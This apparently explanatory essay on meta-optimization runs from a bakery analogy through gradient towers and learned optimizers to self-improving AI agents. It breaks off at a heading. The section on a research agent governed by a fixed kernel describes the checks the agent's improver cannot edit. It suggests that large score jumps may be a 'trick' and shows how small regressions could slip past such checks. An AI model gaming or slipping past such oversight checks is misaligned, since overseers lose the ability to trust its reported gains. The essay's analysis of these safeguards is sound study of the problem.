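# Optimizing the optimizers: how levels of improvement stack up, and what more of them would mean for the long-run future

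## What it means to optimize an optimizer

Meta-optimization is optimization whose object is itself an optimizer. Broadly, an optimizer is any process that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score better by some standard, called its objective. The full set of possibilities open to it is its search space. A baker adjusting a bread recipe is an optimizer. The search space is every combination of flour, water, salt, proving time and oven heat, and the objective might be the number of loaves sold by noon. An optimizer has to do better than chance, but it need not find the best possibility. The margin by which it beats chance gives a rough measure of how much optimizing it has done. If only one random recipe in a million would sell as well as the baker's, the recipe represents about 20 bits of optimization, since 2 to the 20th power is about a million.

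The bread is the object level, which is what all the effort ultimately improves. A meta level is a process that changes how another process makes improvements. Optimizers form a stack when each one improves the one below it.

This way of thinking has no single founding text. Programmers were using one optimization method to tune another by the late 1970s. Economists had their own accounts of how firms and markets select, and biologists had theirs of natural selection. Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who distinguished three kinds of work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on optimization, were among the writers on the future of technology who combined some of these ideas. The exact meaning of "optimization" is still unsettled, even among people who study it. *Defining optimization*, a research agenda, lists a formal definition among its core open problems.

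### One bakery, four levels

The baker changes one thing in the recipe each morning and keeps the change if the day's sales go up. The manager notices that rain or a street fair can also affect sales, so the baker might reject a good recipe or keep a bad one. She leaves the recipe alone and changes how the baker chooses between recipes. The baker now makes the old and new loaves side by side for a week, and switches only if the new one outsells the old.

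The owner has several shops, each with a manager who revises testing procedures in her own way. One studies the sales ledger, and another copies the rival across the street. After two years, the owner keeps the manager whose shop has improved its procedures most and lets the others go. An investor sits above the owner and compares owners. One owner promotes managers by seniority and another by results, and the investor moves her money to the second.

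| Level | What varies | What counts as better | Time for one trial | Trials in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Recipes | Loaves sold | One week | About 500 |
| Manager | Ways of testing recipes | Speed at which recipes improve | Three months | 40 |
| Owner | Managers | Speed at which testing improves | Two years | 5 |
| Investor | Owners | Quality of the managers they pick | Five years | 2 |

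The numbers are invented, but the pattern in the last column is hard to avoid. The manager can score a testing procedure only after the baker's whole search has run under it for a while, and the owner can score a manager only after that manager has tried several procedures. Each level up therefore gets less evidence, and gets it more slowly, unless someone can run many shops at once.

The test for a genuine new level is that it changes the rule by which the level below makes changes. In symbols, let *x* be the recipe and let the baker's rule be *A*, with settings *θ* (how long to test, how large a difference in sales to demand):

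*x*(next) = *A*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)

The baker changes *x*. The manager changes *θ*, and she does so by a rule of her own, *B*, with settings *φ*:

*θ*(next) = *B*<sub>φ</sub>(*θ*)

The owner changes *φ* by replacing the person who carries it, and the investor changes how *φ* gets replaced. The level of an act depends on what it changes, whatever the person's job title. If the investor calls the shop and asks for less salt, she is changing *x*, so that act is at the object level.

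### Four arrangements that look alike

A chain of command can have many ranks without having a meta level. Suppose the investor wants less salt and tells the owner, who tells the manager, who tells the baker. Four people have handled the order, but they all still make changes the way they did before. An organization chart is therefore a poor guide to the number of levels in a stack.

Nested search is harder to distinguish from optimizing an optimizer. The baker might try five flours, finding the best amount of water for each before moving on to the next. Each step of the slow search over flours then contains a fast search over water. But the method for finding the right amount of water stays the same from flour to flour, and only the problem changes, so the two searches form one optimizer with nested steps.

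Meta-optimization proper usually has the same nested structure, except that the slow search is over ways to run the fast one. The manager's work is an example. The terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" are most useful when reserved for this case. The inner loop is the faster search that somebody wants to improve, and the outer loop is the slower search that improves it.

In a closed loop, the improved product feeds back into the process that improves it, so no separate higher level is needed. Suppose one page of the bakery's recipe book describes how to try out changes. If the bakers test and revise that page just as they do the rye recipe, a better version of it helps them make better changes to the whole book, including that page.

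Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, built a small version of this from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Ordinarily, researchers write a fixed algorithm that adjusts most of those numbers. They can automate the search for that algorithm, but then they have to write the algorithm that does the searching, and however many levels they stack this way, they still have to design the top one. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network can overwrite all of its own numbers, including the ones that govern how it will overwrite them next time. The only thing they left outside the network was a selection rule, which keeps a pool of versions, gives more running time to those with a higher average reward, and adds each newly modified version to the pool.

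Their first task was a choice between two levers, one of which gave a reward of 1 and the other nothing. Starting from random numbers, the network learned to pull the rewarding lever every time after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. Ordinary hill climbing, which makes random changes of a fixed kind and keeps the best result, did just as well, so self-modification gave no advantage on this task. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hill climbing improved more slowly than the self-modifying network. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection had favoured versions that were good at changing themselves as well as versions that were good at balancing. The evidence is suggestive but thin, since it comes from five runs in which the pole stayed up for about 100 steps, and they describe their own evaluation as minimalistic.

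Kirsch and Schmidhuber also point out that self-modification alone does not close the loop. A network with a fixed program and a large enough memory can imitate any network that rewrites itself, and in both designs something has to set the starting values. If a human-designed algorithm sets them, the self-modifying network is just the bottom of an ordinary stack. They leave open whether their selection rule is itself a minimal meta-optimizer. By the bakery test it probably is. The rule writes no changes of its own, but it selects among versions that differ in how they make changes, as the owner does when she chooses among managers. A closed loop may therefore be a matter of degree, with nearly all of the improving done inside the loop and a little outside.

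### The protected level

That sliver is an example of a protected level, the part of a stack that improves other parts but that nothing improves. In the bakery, it is the investor's way of judging owners. If she backs whoever impresses her at dinner, she may keep doing so for thirty years while the recipes, testing procedures and managers all improve. In the recipe book, it is the habit of keeping whatever sells, which nothing written in the book can override.

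Many things in a bakery stay fixed without being protected levels. The boiling point of water, for example, limits what the baker can do but doesn't improve anything. Whether a level is protected also depends on where we say the stack ends. Once a pension fund starts comparing investors and dropping the sentimental ones, the fund's judgement replaces the investor's as the protected level.

### Two ways for levels to multiply

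When people say that levels of optimization "multiply", they may mean that the number of levels is growing, or that the gains at one level scale the gains at another. The first can be true without the second.

Suppose the baker runs 50 trials a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success makes the bread 1% better. The bread then improves by roughly 5% a year. Two extra recipe fixes worth 1% each would add 2 points to that year's total. But if the manager doubles the success rate, the yearly improvement rises from 5% to 10%, and if somebody else also doubles the number of trials, it rises to 20%. Together the two doublings quadruple the improvement because it is roughly the number of trials times the success rate times the gain per success.

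Vance (2011), in *Levels of action*, describes the contrast in terms of everyday work: actions that improve the world directly tend to add up, while actions that make other actions more effective tend to multiply. Her example is a course of ten typing classes, each of which makes the student 20% faster, for a total factor of 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2. The arithmetic is right, but the example is a bad one because fingers can only move so fast, and real training reaches that limit early. A hundred such classes would take a typist from 20 words a minute to more than 1.6 billion. Gains multiply only as long as the level below can absorb the improvement and successive gains don't use up the same room for improvement.

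One small factor also makes the whole product small. A bakery with an excellent testing procedure and no baker sells nothing. An additional level that leaves everything below it unchanged multiplies the result by one, and if it costs money or slows decisions, the factor is less than one. A consultant who advises the investor on how to pick owners adds a level to the stack, but may not make the bread improve any faster.

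### Whether evolution and markets are optimizers

Bakers and computer programs have objectives that somebody can state in advance. Much of the writing on stacked optimization also treats natural selection and markets as optimizers, but the word fits them only approximately, mainly because it is hard to name one quantity that either process reliably increases.

For natural selection, the obvious candidate is fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring. In the early twentieth century, the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher derived what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, the theorem equates the increase in a population's mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance is never negative, the theorem appeared to guarantee that mean fitness could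 never fall.

Natural selection does not always increase a population's mean fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch separates two claims that are combined in the picture of evolution as hill climbing: that populations come to rest where mean fitness is at a peak, and that selection moves them uphill until then. Both hold in simple models with one gene, random mating and fitness that does not depend on what other individuals do. Both can fail in other conditions. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls over time even though selection is the only cause at work. Parents pass on shuffled combinations of genes, and a gene that helped the parent can do harm when combined with different genes in the offspring.

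Competition between neighbours is a more intuitive example. A tree that grows taller than those around it gets more light, so selection favours height. When every tree is tall, each gets about as much light as before but has to put energy into a tall trunk. Each increase in height helped the tree that grew taller, but together they left the forest worse off.

Defenders of the optimizing view now make narrower claims, some of them good. *The purpose of adaptation* argues that Fisher's theorem supports the idea that organisms will look as if they were built to maximize their own fitness, though they may not succeed. That fits the trees, each of which has the best height available given its neighbours. It fits less well with sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against it and two copies cause disease, so the population settles into a mixture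 in which some people are always born with the disease. Birch concludes that biologists probably shouldn't look for a universal principle of maximization, and would do better to show, trait by trait, that the conditions for maximization were met.

Some economists deny that there is any standard for judging how well a market performs. According to Sugden's *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, Friedrich Hayek thought the price system solves a real economic problem, so it makes sense to ask how well it does so, while James Buchanan thought the market is not a solution to any collective problem. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, Buchanan argued that people have no complete list of preferences before they enter the market and find out what they will choose only by choosing, so even an all-knowing planner could not work out the result beforehand and compare the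 market with it. He later went further in *The Market as a Creative Process* (1991), written with Vanberg, arguing that the market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything" (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2022).

The standard theorems of economics count against this, because they show that under ideal conditions trade leads to an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A participant in the online discussion *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* concedes that these conditions are very unrealistic, but still uses the theorems to argue that markets do something none of their members does alone. Another participant objects that anyone can watch a process, see what increased, and call that its objective. For example, a country's output may rise every year even if the country isn't optimizing for output.

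A useful reply to that objection, from the same thread, is to ask whether the process can be retargeted. If the climate turns cold, the same mechanism of natural selection starts producing thicker fur. Water running downhill seems to fail this test, since it is hard to say what a different "downhill" would mean, though one participant disputes that. Markets pass fairly well. If a government taxes sugar, bakeries will start finding recipes with less of it, without coordinating.

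Retargeting is enough to justify the word "optimizer" for most purposes, as long as whoever uses the word also states the objective. If a city speeds up its bankruptcy courts, bakeries that make bread people will pay for may replace the others sooner. That improves an optimizer if the objective is profit. If the objective is the health of the people who eat the bread, faster bankruptcies might help, or they might only get sweeter bread onto the shelves sooner.

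## How stacked optimizers work in software

In software, people can build a stack of optimizers, run it with and without its upper levels, and measure what each level adds and the resources it uses. In most of this work the object level is a neural network's adjustable numbers, called its weights.

The standard way to improve weights is gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples (the loss) and works out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It then moves every weight a little way downhill:

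new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A training run repeats this thousands or millions of times. To save time, the program usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the estimate noisy. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Somebody has to choose the step size, or learning rate. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the weights can overshoot the minimum and end up with a higher error than before.

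### A step size that adjusts itself

Two successive gradients contain a hint about whether the last step was too short or too long. If the slope still points the same way after the step, a longer step would have gone lower. If the slope has changed sign, the step overshot the bottom. Multiplying the two gradients gives a positive number in the first case and a negative one in the second, which suggests a rule:

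new step size = old step size + *k* × (current gradient × previous gradient)

This is gradient descent again, applied to the step size. The current weight equals the previous weight minus the step size times the previous gradient. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the step size is minus the product of the current and previous gradients. To reduce the loss, the program therefore adds that product, multiplied by a small number *k*, to the step size. With many weights, the program multiplies the two gradients for each weight and adds up the results.

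The curve *f*(*w*) = *w*²/2 has its lowest point at zero, and its gradient at any *w* is *w*. Suppose gradient descent starts at *w* = 10 with a step size of 0.01 and *k* = 0.001. The first step has no earlier gradient to compare with, so it uses 0.01 and takes *w* to 9.9. The rule then adds 0.001 × 9.9 × 10 = 0.099 to the step size, raising it to 0.109, and the second step takes *w* to about 8.82.

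| After step | Step size used | *w* | *w* with the step size fixed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 8.82 | 9.80 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 7.09 | 9.70 |
| 10 | 0.332 | 0.51 | 9.04 |

The gain is large, but the step size levels off at about a third. As *w* approaches zero, the gradients shrink, so their product changes the step size less and less. A step size of 1 would have reached the bottom of this curve in one step, so the outer rule improved a bad setting but did not find the best one.

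The rule can't correct every bad setting. With a starting step size of 10, *w* goes from 10 to −90 and then to 729. The product of the last two gradients is then so large and negative that the rule lowers the step size to about −57. A negative step size moves *w* uphill, so the next step takes it to about 42,000.

### Towers of optimizers

The rule has replaced one number that a person must choose, the step size, with another, *k*. A further rule could adjust *k*, another could adjust that rule's own *k*, and so on. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022) built and measured such stacks.

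The algebra had been the obstacle, because earlier researchers worked out the step-size rule by hand. This is easy for SGD but messy for more elaborate optimizers such as Adam, a popular method that uses running averages of past gradients. A tower would require redoing the algebra for every combination of levels. But machine-learning software already computes gradients automatically, by recording each calculation that leads to the loss and then working backwards through the record. Ordinarily the program cuts the record off at the current weights so that it doesn't grow with every step. Chandra and colleagues moved the cut slightly further back so that the record included the step size, and the software then computed the step size's gradient along with all the others.

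After that, the line of code that updates the step size calls an optimizer. The programmer can use any optimizer there, including one whose own step size is adjusted by another optimizer. The number at the top is the tower's protected level, which nothing adjusts.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained by SGD with a step size of 0.01 misclassified 8.99% of the test digits. Adding a level of SGD to adjust the step size reduced the error to 4.81%. Using Adam for the adjustment gave about the same error (4.86%) and raised the step size to 0.45 by the end of training. A fresh run of ordinary SGD that used 0.45 from the start had an error of only 2.80%. Someone who already knew the right step size would therefore have done better with ordinary SGD, because the stacked optimizer loses training time while it is still adjusting the step size.

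The larger tests came out similarly:

- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Chandra and colleagues tried nine combinations of good and bad settings for a mid-sized image network. The extra level matched or improved the final accuracy in all nine. In a longer run it also learned to lower the step size over time, on a schedule much like one that experts had designed by hand.
- On a network that predicts Tolstoy's prose one character at a time, the score was perplexity, for which lower is better. With the experts' step size the extra level made no real difference (5.41 with it, 5.27 without). With a step size 20 times too small, it improved the score from 8.71 to 6.51.
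- On Caltech-256, another set of photographs, they adapted a large image network that had already been through training. A step size of one in a million gave 91.5% error without the extra level and 11% with it.

Adding levels made the human's choice of starting step size matter less. In a preprint of the same work, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) stacked plain SGD on MNIST and found that each new level widened the range of workable starting step sizes by roughly a factor of ten, until the benefit ran out at five or six levels. The published version reports the same trend on CIFAR-10 and Tolstoy, where three levels gave reasonable results across several orders of magnitude of starting step size. Nearly all of the extra tolerance was for step sizes that started too small. When they start far too large, training diverges before the upper levels can act, much as in the example above.

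The tower also needed human help to adjust itself. On networks bigger than the MNIST one, training diverged if the upper levels started with large step sizes, so Chandra and colleagues gave each level a smaller starting step size than the level below it. They used one recipe when the bottom step size was small and another when it was larger. Choosing between the recipes takes some of the knowledge the tower was supposed to make unnecessary.

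Each level added only 1–2% to the running time, and the increase stayed linear up to the 50 levels the preprint tested. But the levels don't multiply the rate of improvement the way the bakery's manager doubled the baker's success rate. A second or third level mostly protects against a bad first guess.

### What the same stack costs by trial and error

Most tuning is instead done by trial and error. Someone picks a setting, trains the network to the end, looks at the result and tries another. If each level of tuning takes 20 trials, tuning the setting takes 20 training runs. Tuning the search method as well takes 400, because each of the 20 search methods needs its own 20 runs. A third level brings the total to 8,000.

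Chandra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took about three hours to train. On one machine, 20 runs would take two and a half days, 400 would take 50 days, and 8,000 would take almost three years. A gradient tower with three extra levels would add about ten minutes to a single run.

The comparison with trial and error makes the tower look better than it is. Trial and error can tune things that have no gradient, such as the number of layers in the network or which optimizer to use, and it evaluates settings by their final results. The tower needs little compute because every level scores the level below after a single step, but a setting that looks good after one step may look terrible after ten thousand.

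### Judging too early

An outer loop may need thousands of updates, each of which reruns the inner loop, so researchers had been scoring settings after perhaps a hundred training steps and hoping that the winners would also do well over a full run. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that they usually didn't. Short-horizon bias is this tendency of the outer loop to pick settings that look good early and fail later.

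Suppose the loss surface is a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes very gently towards the lowest point. Noisy gradients bounce the weights from side to side between the walls. Cutting the step size reduces the bouncing at once, and the loss drops. It also nearly stops progress along the valley floor, but the effect of this on the loss shows up only much later. An outer loop that tunes the step size using the loss only a few steps ahead therefore keeps cutting it.

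Wu and colleagues built a mathematical version of this valley with 1,000 dimensions and ran SGD with momentum on it, momentum being a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. They compared three ways of setting the step size and momentum over 250 steps:

- Choosing the values that gave the lowest loss on the very next step ended with a loss of 63.86.
- Keeping the best fixed values throughout ended at 42.19.
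- Choosing the whole schedule to minimize the loss at step 250 ended at 4.25.

The short-sighted outer loop did worse than using no schedule. The far-sighted one kept the step size high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and then began to reduce the step size.

The bias also appeared on real data. Training on MNIST for 20,000 steps with a schedule fitted to do well after 100 ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher than with a schedule fitted for the full 20,000, though the gap in misread digits was smaller. Using the same batch of examples for all of the outer loop's trial steps removed their noise but caused the opposite problem, with step sizes so large that training became unstable.

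Wu and colleagues also warn that a better outer loop can make this worse. In some of their early attempts, the outer loop was too weak to reach the settings that scored best, and got stuck on others that happened to work. A stronger outer loop would have moved past them. A weak outer loop may also be part of why Chandra's towers did well despite looking only one step ahead. Wu's team made 100 outer updates for every 10 training steps to make sure the outer loop optimized its score thoroughly, whereas the towers adjust each setting once per step. Many of the towers' gains also came from raising step sizes that had started far too low, and looking only one step ahead is enough to get that correction right. Neither paper tests this explanation.

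Lengthening the horizon helps on some problems but not all. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports an experiment with training runs short enough for the outer loop to take the whole run into account. This gave much better final results on two simple datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The paper suggests that on harder problems the outer loop may get stuck on mediocre settings even when it accounts for the whole run.

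### Learned optimizers

More ambitiously, the outer loop can search for the whole update rule. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that takes in the gradient and some history for each weight and outputs the change to make. The outer loop trains it by having it train other networks and scoring how well they perform.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, trained an optimizer on a large scale for the time, using about 6,000 small tasks and 1,024 processors. Each task took under a tenth of a second per step. Running every task to completion would have taken too much compute, so they at first scored the optimizer after 240 to 360 steps. Training on more tasks made it markedly better on tasks it had not seen. With no tuning, it did slightly better on average than Adam did after 14 trials of different learning rates on each task,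 although results varied widely and hand-designed methods did better on some tasks.

As a final test, they used the learned optimizer to train new learned optimizers from scratch. They compare this to the moment when a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, can first compile itself. The comparison is apt, but compiling itself shows only that a compiler is complete enough to handle a difficult program. It doesn't make the compiler better. Gains would compound only if each generation of optimizer trained a better successor than the previous generation did, which is a much stronger claim than that an optimizer can train a successor at all.

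Learned optimizers then took much more computing to train, but they did not become standard tools. VeLO, which Metz and another team released in 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months to train (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that this was about ten times the computing used for GPT-3, and that VeLO still stopped working well on networks with more than 600 million weights.

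Training the Celo2 optimizer took 4.5 hours on graphics processors and used four tasks that involve classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in its own training. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 was competitive with a well-tuned version of Adam. On a large image-recognition task, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

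Much of this improvement came from reducing what the outer loop had to learn. The previous version, Celo, learned both the update rule and the step-size schedule, and failed on large tasks. For Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues had the outer loop learn only the rule and went back to choosing the step size by hand, from seven candidates per task. That fits with short-horizon bias, which leads an outer loop to choose poor step-size schedules. The researchers also acted as an outer loop themselves, comparing different sizes for the small network, ways of scaling its output and training recipes. Some of these choices mattered a great deal.

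The best test of how much the learned part contributes is a comparison with Muon, a strong hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Celo2 borrows Muon's main idea, a mathematical adjustment that evens out each update across directions. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in applying that adjustment to the output of its learned network instead of a running average of past gradients. On a language model with 124 million weights, this version effectively tied with Muon, finishing with a loss of 3.3559 to Muon's 3.3564. The standard version of Celo2 finished slightly behind, at 3.3679. Celo2 also uses more memory than Adam, and each training step takes about 1.3 times as long.

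Two later papers make further progress on the horizon problem. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train learned optimizers for long runs using only very small tasks, partly by having them imitate Adam or Muon. The resulting version of Celo2 beat a well-tuned Adam variant on every task in the paper and was again competitive with Muon on language models. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), an optimizer whose training covered only 160 steps trained language models for 100,000 steps without breaking down. Wu and colleagues had expected such long runs to fail without a correction for the bias, so their warning now looks too strong as a general rule.

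By late 2026, learned optimizers took little compute to train, worked on models far larger than those in their training, and often beat Adam. After a decade of work, using an outer loop to search for update rules produced optimizers about as good as the best hand-designed method, partly because they built on human designs.

### Language models as the outer loop

The methods described so far adjust numbers. Large language models can also propose changes to text and code, so an outer loop can rewrite instructions or whole programs. *metaTextGrad* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) builds on systems in which one language model improves another's prompt by criticizing the other model's answers. It adds a level that rewrites the improver's own instructions and rearranges its parts to suit a given kind of task. This raised average scores across several benchmarks by up to 6 percentage points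 over the best alternative.

Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, went further by having a language model write new search methods. Their inner loop came from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and works much like the baker. A language model proposes a change to the settings for training a small text-predicting network. The program trains the network for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and discards it otherwise. The score is bits per byte, roughly how much space the network would need to store unseen text, so lower is better. The score started at about 1.1, and each run allowed 30 proposals.

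Qu and Lu added two kinds of outer loop above the inner loop. The first, an adjuster, reviewed the results after every five proposals, froze settings that weren't helping and suggested others. The second, a method writer, ran after every ten. It read the inner loop's code, chose a technique from a neighbouring field and wrote a program that changed how the inner loop searched. The same language model did all of these jobs, so a stronger model at the top can't explain the results. The table gives the change in bits per byte over each run.

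| What was running | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop alone | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| With the adjuster | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| With the adjuster and method writer | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 |
| With the method writer only | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 |

The full stack improved the network five times as much as the inner loop alone. But all four large gains came from the same discovery, that processing fewer examples per training step allowed more steps in the five minutes. Karpathy's original number of examples per step suited a more powerful chip than the one Qu and Lu used.

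The inner loop kept missing this because the language model always tried increasing the number of examples per step first. On its own, the inner loop kept repeating the same few proposals, at one point through 22 rejections in a row. The adjuster made the search more varied, but after the increase failed, it froze that setting, which ruled out a decrease as well. One of the method writer's programs kept a list of recent attempts and blocked the inner loop from repeating them. In that run, the search soon turned to smaller batches.

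That is a believable account of how an outer loop can help, but the last row of the table undermines it. Qu and Lu report that the newly written code never took effect in those three runs. If so, those runs used only the inner loop, and two of them still made the big discovery. That makes two successes in six runs without working new code and two in three with it. If the code had no effect, a gap at least that large would still turn up about 40% of the time. Qu and Lu acknowledge that three runs per group are too few and that at least ten would be needed.

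The method writer passes the bakery test for a new level, but it is doubtful whether it counts as an optimizer, because it kept any program that loaded without an error, and nothing checked whether the inner loop searched better afterwards. This is why the extra level took so little time, about three minutes per session with two sessions per run. Comparing 20 candidate search methods properly would require running the inner loop several times with each one, and the time needed for trial and error would multiply again.

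Even the check on loading was fragile. In a preliminary run, a bug made the system revert to its original code every time without an error message, and Qu and Lu had to discard the run. They suggest that the method writer might eventually improve its own procedure too, but say this would first need evidence that changes at that level make things better rather than just different.

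## Where a stack of optimizers ends

Any optimizer could have another one above it, so whoever builds a stack has to decide where to stop, which is partly a matter of arithmetic. They also have to decide what governs the top level, since there is no level above it to do so.

### When another level pays

Suppose a baker has *T* months, which she can spend baking or improving her methods. Each month of improvement raises her monthly output by a fraction *r* of what it was at the start. If she spends the first *s* months on improvement, her total output, measured in months of ordinary baking, is

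output = (*T* − *s*)(1 + *rs*)

One more month of improvement adds *r* to each remaining month of baking, for a gain of *r*(*T* − *s*). It costs her a month of baking at the current rate, which is 1 + *rs*. She should stop improving when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

*s* = *T*/2 − 1/(2*r*)

This is positive only if *rT* is greater than 1. With *r* = 0.1, improvement is a waste of time unless she has more than 10 months. With 12 months, she should spend one on improvement, and she gets 12.1 months' worth of bread instead of 12. With 60 months, she should spend 25, and she gets 122.5 instead of 60.

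Extra users have the same effect as extra time. Five bakers with a year each have 60 months between them. If each spends five months on a different improvement, and they all use every improvement for the remaining seven, together they also produce 122.5. A better method is barely worth a month's work if one baker will use it for a year, but it could be worth years of work if a thousand bakeries will use it.

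Suppose the baker can also work at a second level, on how she makes improvements, and each month of this raises *r* by a tenth of its starting value. With these numbers, the second level raises her output only if she has more than 30 months. With 60, her best plan is to spend about 12 months on the second level, 22 on improving her methods and 26 on baking, for an output of about 152. That is 24% more than with one level of improvement, whereas the first level doubled her output. With only 12 months, spending one at the second level would cut her output from 12.1 to about 11.1.

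The formula overstates the value of higher levels because it assumes that improvements never get harder to find and that every attempt works. If half the attempts fail, *r* is halved, and the baker needs 20 months instead of 10 for any improvement to be worthwhile. Trial and error at the upper levels also multiplies the work each attempt takes, as it does in software. So a stack should often end after one or two levels simply because nobody will use the results for long enough to justify more.

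### A rule that people set

The simplest top level is a fixed rule, such as the step size a programmer chooses for the top of a gradient tower. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a much more elaborate one. Its system is a research agent, a language model with tools for actions such as running experiments. Another language model, the improver, reads the records of recent runs and looks for a weakness. It then proposes one change to the agent's files and predicts which tasks the change will help with. Those files include the improver's own instructions, so the improver can change how it works.

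It can't change the kernel, a fixed program that tests every proposal. The kernel rejects any change that touches its own files or more than 12 files. It then tests the changed agent on two sets of tasks, one held out. It accepts the change only if neither score falls by more than 0.03, an allowance for noise, and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. A person must review any gain of more than 0.3, presumably because such a big jump is more likely to be a mistake or a trick than a real improvement.

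People can inspect a rule like this and undo any change that got past it. But because the rule doesn't change, neither do its blind spots. If the kernel always compares a change with the current version, ten changes could each make the agent 0.02 worse and still pass, leaving it 0.2 worse overall. Five changes that each raised the cost by half would multiply it by more than seven. Nothing below the kernel could correct this, so the people above it would have to notice the problem.

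Some fixed rules check much less. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent writes several alternative changes to its own code. A gate then checks that each changed agent runs, can still connect to the programs around it, and has altered only what it was allowed to. On its own, a gate like this keeps the system working but doesn't show whether it has improved. Qu and Lu's method writer, which kept any program that loaded, had the same weakness.

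### Death and bankruptcy

A stack of optimizers can also end in real outcomes. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes firms, living things and some AI systems as nested loops. The inner loop learns quickly from little experience, but its objective may be wrong. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but it works on what Branwen calls ground truth, such as whether a company goes bankrupt or an animal dies without offspring. The outer loop shapes the inner one and limits how far it can go wrong.

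For example, a company may plan for years with excellent software but a mistaken idea of what its customers want. Bankruptcy stops it whether or not anyone there has noticed the mistake. Real outcomes can end the regress this way because they take effect without anyone having to judge them. Bankruptcy is a less pure case than death because people write the laws that decide when a company has failed.

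The main drawback is that outcomes like these carry very little information. Branwen gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them. If the business fails, the cause might have been the accountant, the choice of city, a new regulation or general inefficiency. The only general way to find out is to watch many businesses and see which decisions are more common among the survivors.

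A fast inner loop is useful because it can handle situations that the slower outer loop can't adapt to in time. Evolution produced the human brain but plays no part in what a person decides on a given day. A person can use that brain to plan for something that will happen decades from now, or only once in a lifetime, whereas natural selection works over many generations.

A slow outer loop also needs a way to copy whatever survives. Branwen argues that companies vary and some fail, but a successful company can't reproduce itself. Even a new division it sets up may have none of what made the parent good. Branwen concludes that corporations don't evolve, and that apart from new technology, the average one is little more efficient than it was 50 years ago. No measurement backs this claim, and it seems too strong, since a franchise copies at least the written part of a successful business. But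 the argument does explain how bankruptcy could keep removing bad companies without making the remaining ones steadily better.

Traditional practices show when slow selection works. Farmers found out every season whether a method had worked, and their survival depended on the result, so farming methods became fairly good. In traditional medicine, many patients recovered or died regardless of the treatment, so remedies that did nothing or did harm could last for centuries.

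### The Gödel machine and self-modifying networks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that the way to avoid an infinite regress of levels is self-reference, where one system can edit all of its own levels.

The purest version is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. The program works on a task while part of it searches for proofs about its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and the utility it is supposed to gain, which is a numerical score for how well things turn out. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite increases expected utility. The rewrite can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

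If the axioms are true, no rewrite can be a mistake in expectation, but proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the language model's training and the tasks, even though it looks like an obvious improvement. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need a formal description of the language model and its future tasks accurate enough to predict the result, and nobody has one.

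Kirsch and Schmidhuber's self-modifying network relied on selection by reward instead of proofs. Kirsch explains the motive in a later thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025): if an AI system cannot improve its own learning algorithm, the abilities of human researchers will always limit it.

A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights but produces only 100 numbers at a time, so a network that rewrites all of its own weights has to use the same numbers more than once. Kirsch and Schmidhuber had each layer produce two lists and multiply every number in one by every number in the other, so two lists of 100 give 10,000 changes.

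They also tested whether the network could learn to learn. They reused the choice between two levers, but swapped the rewarding lever at random intervals. The network adapted to the swaps only when it received its latest reward as an input. Self-modification and selection had therefore produced a simple learning rule that nobody wrote, though only for a very easy problem.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

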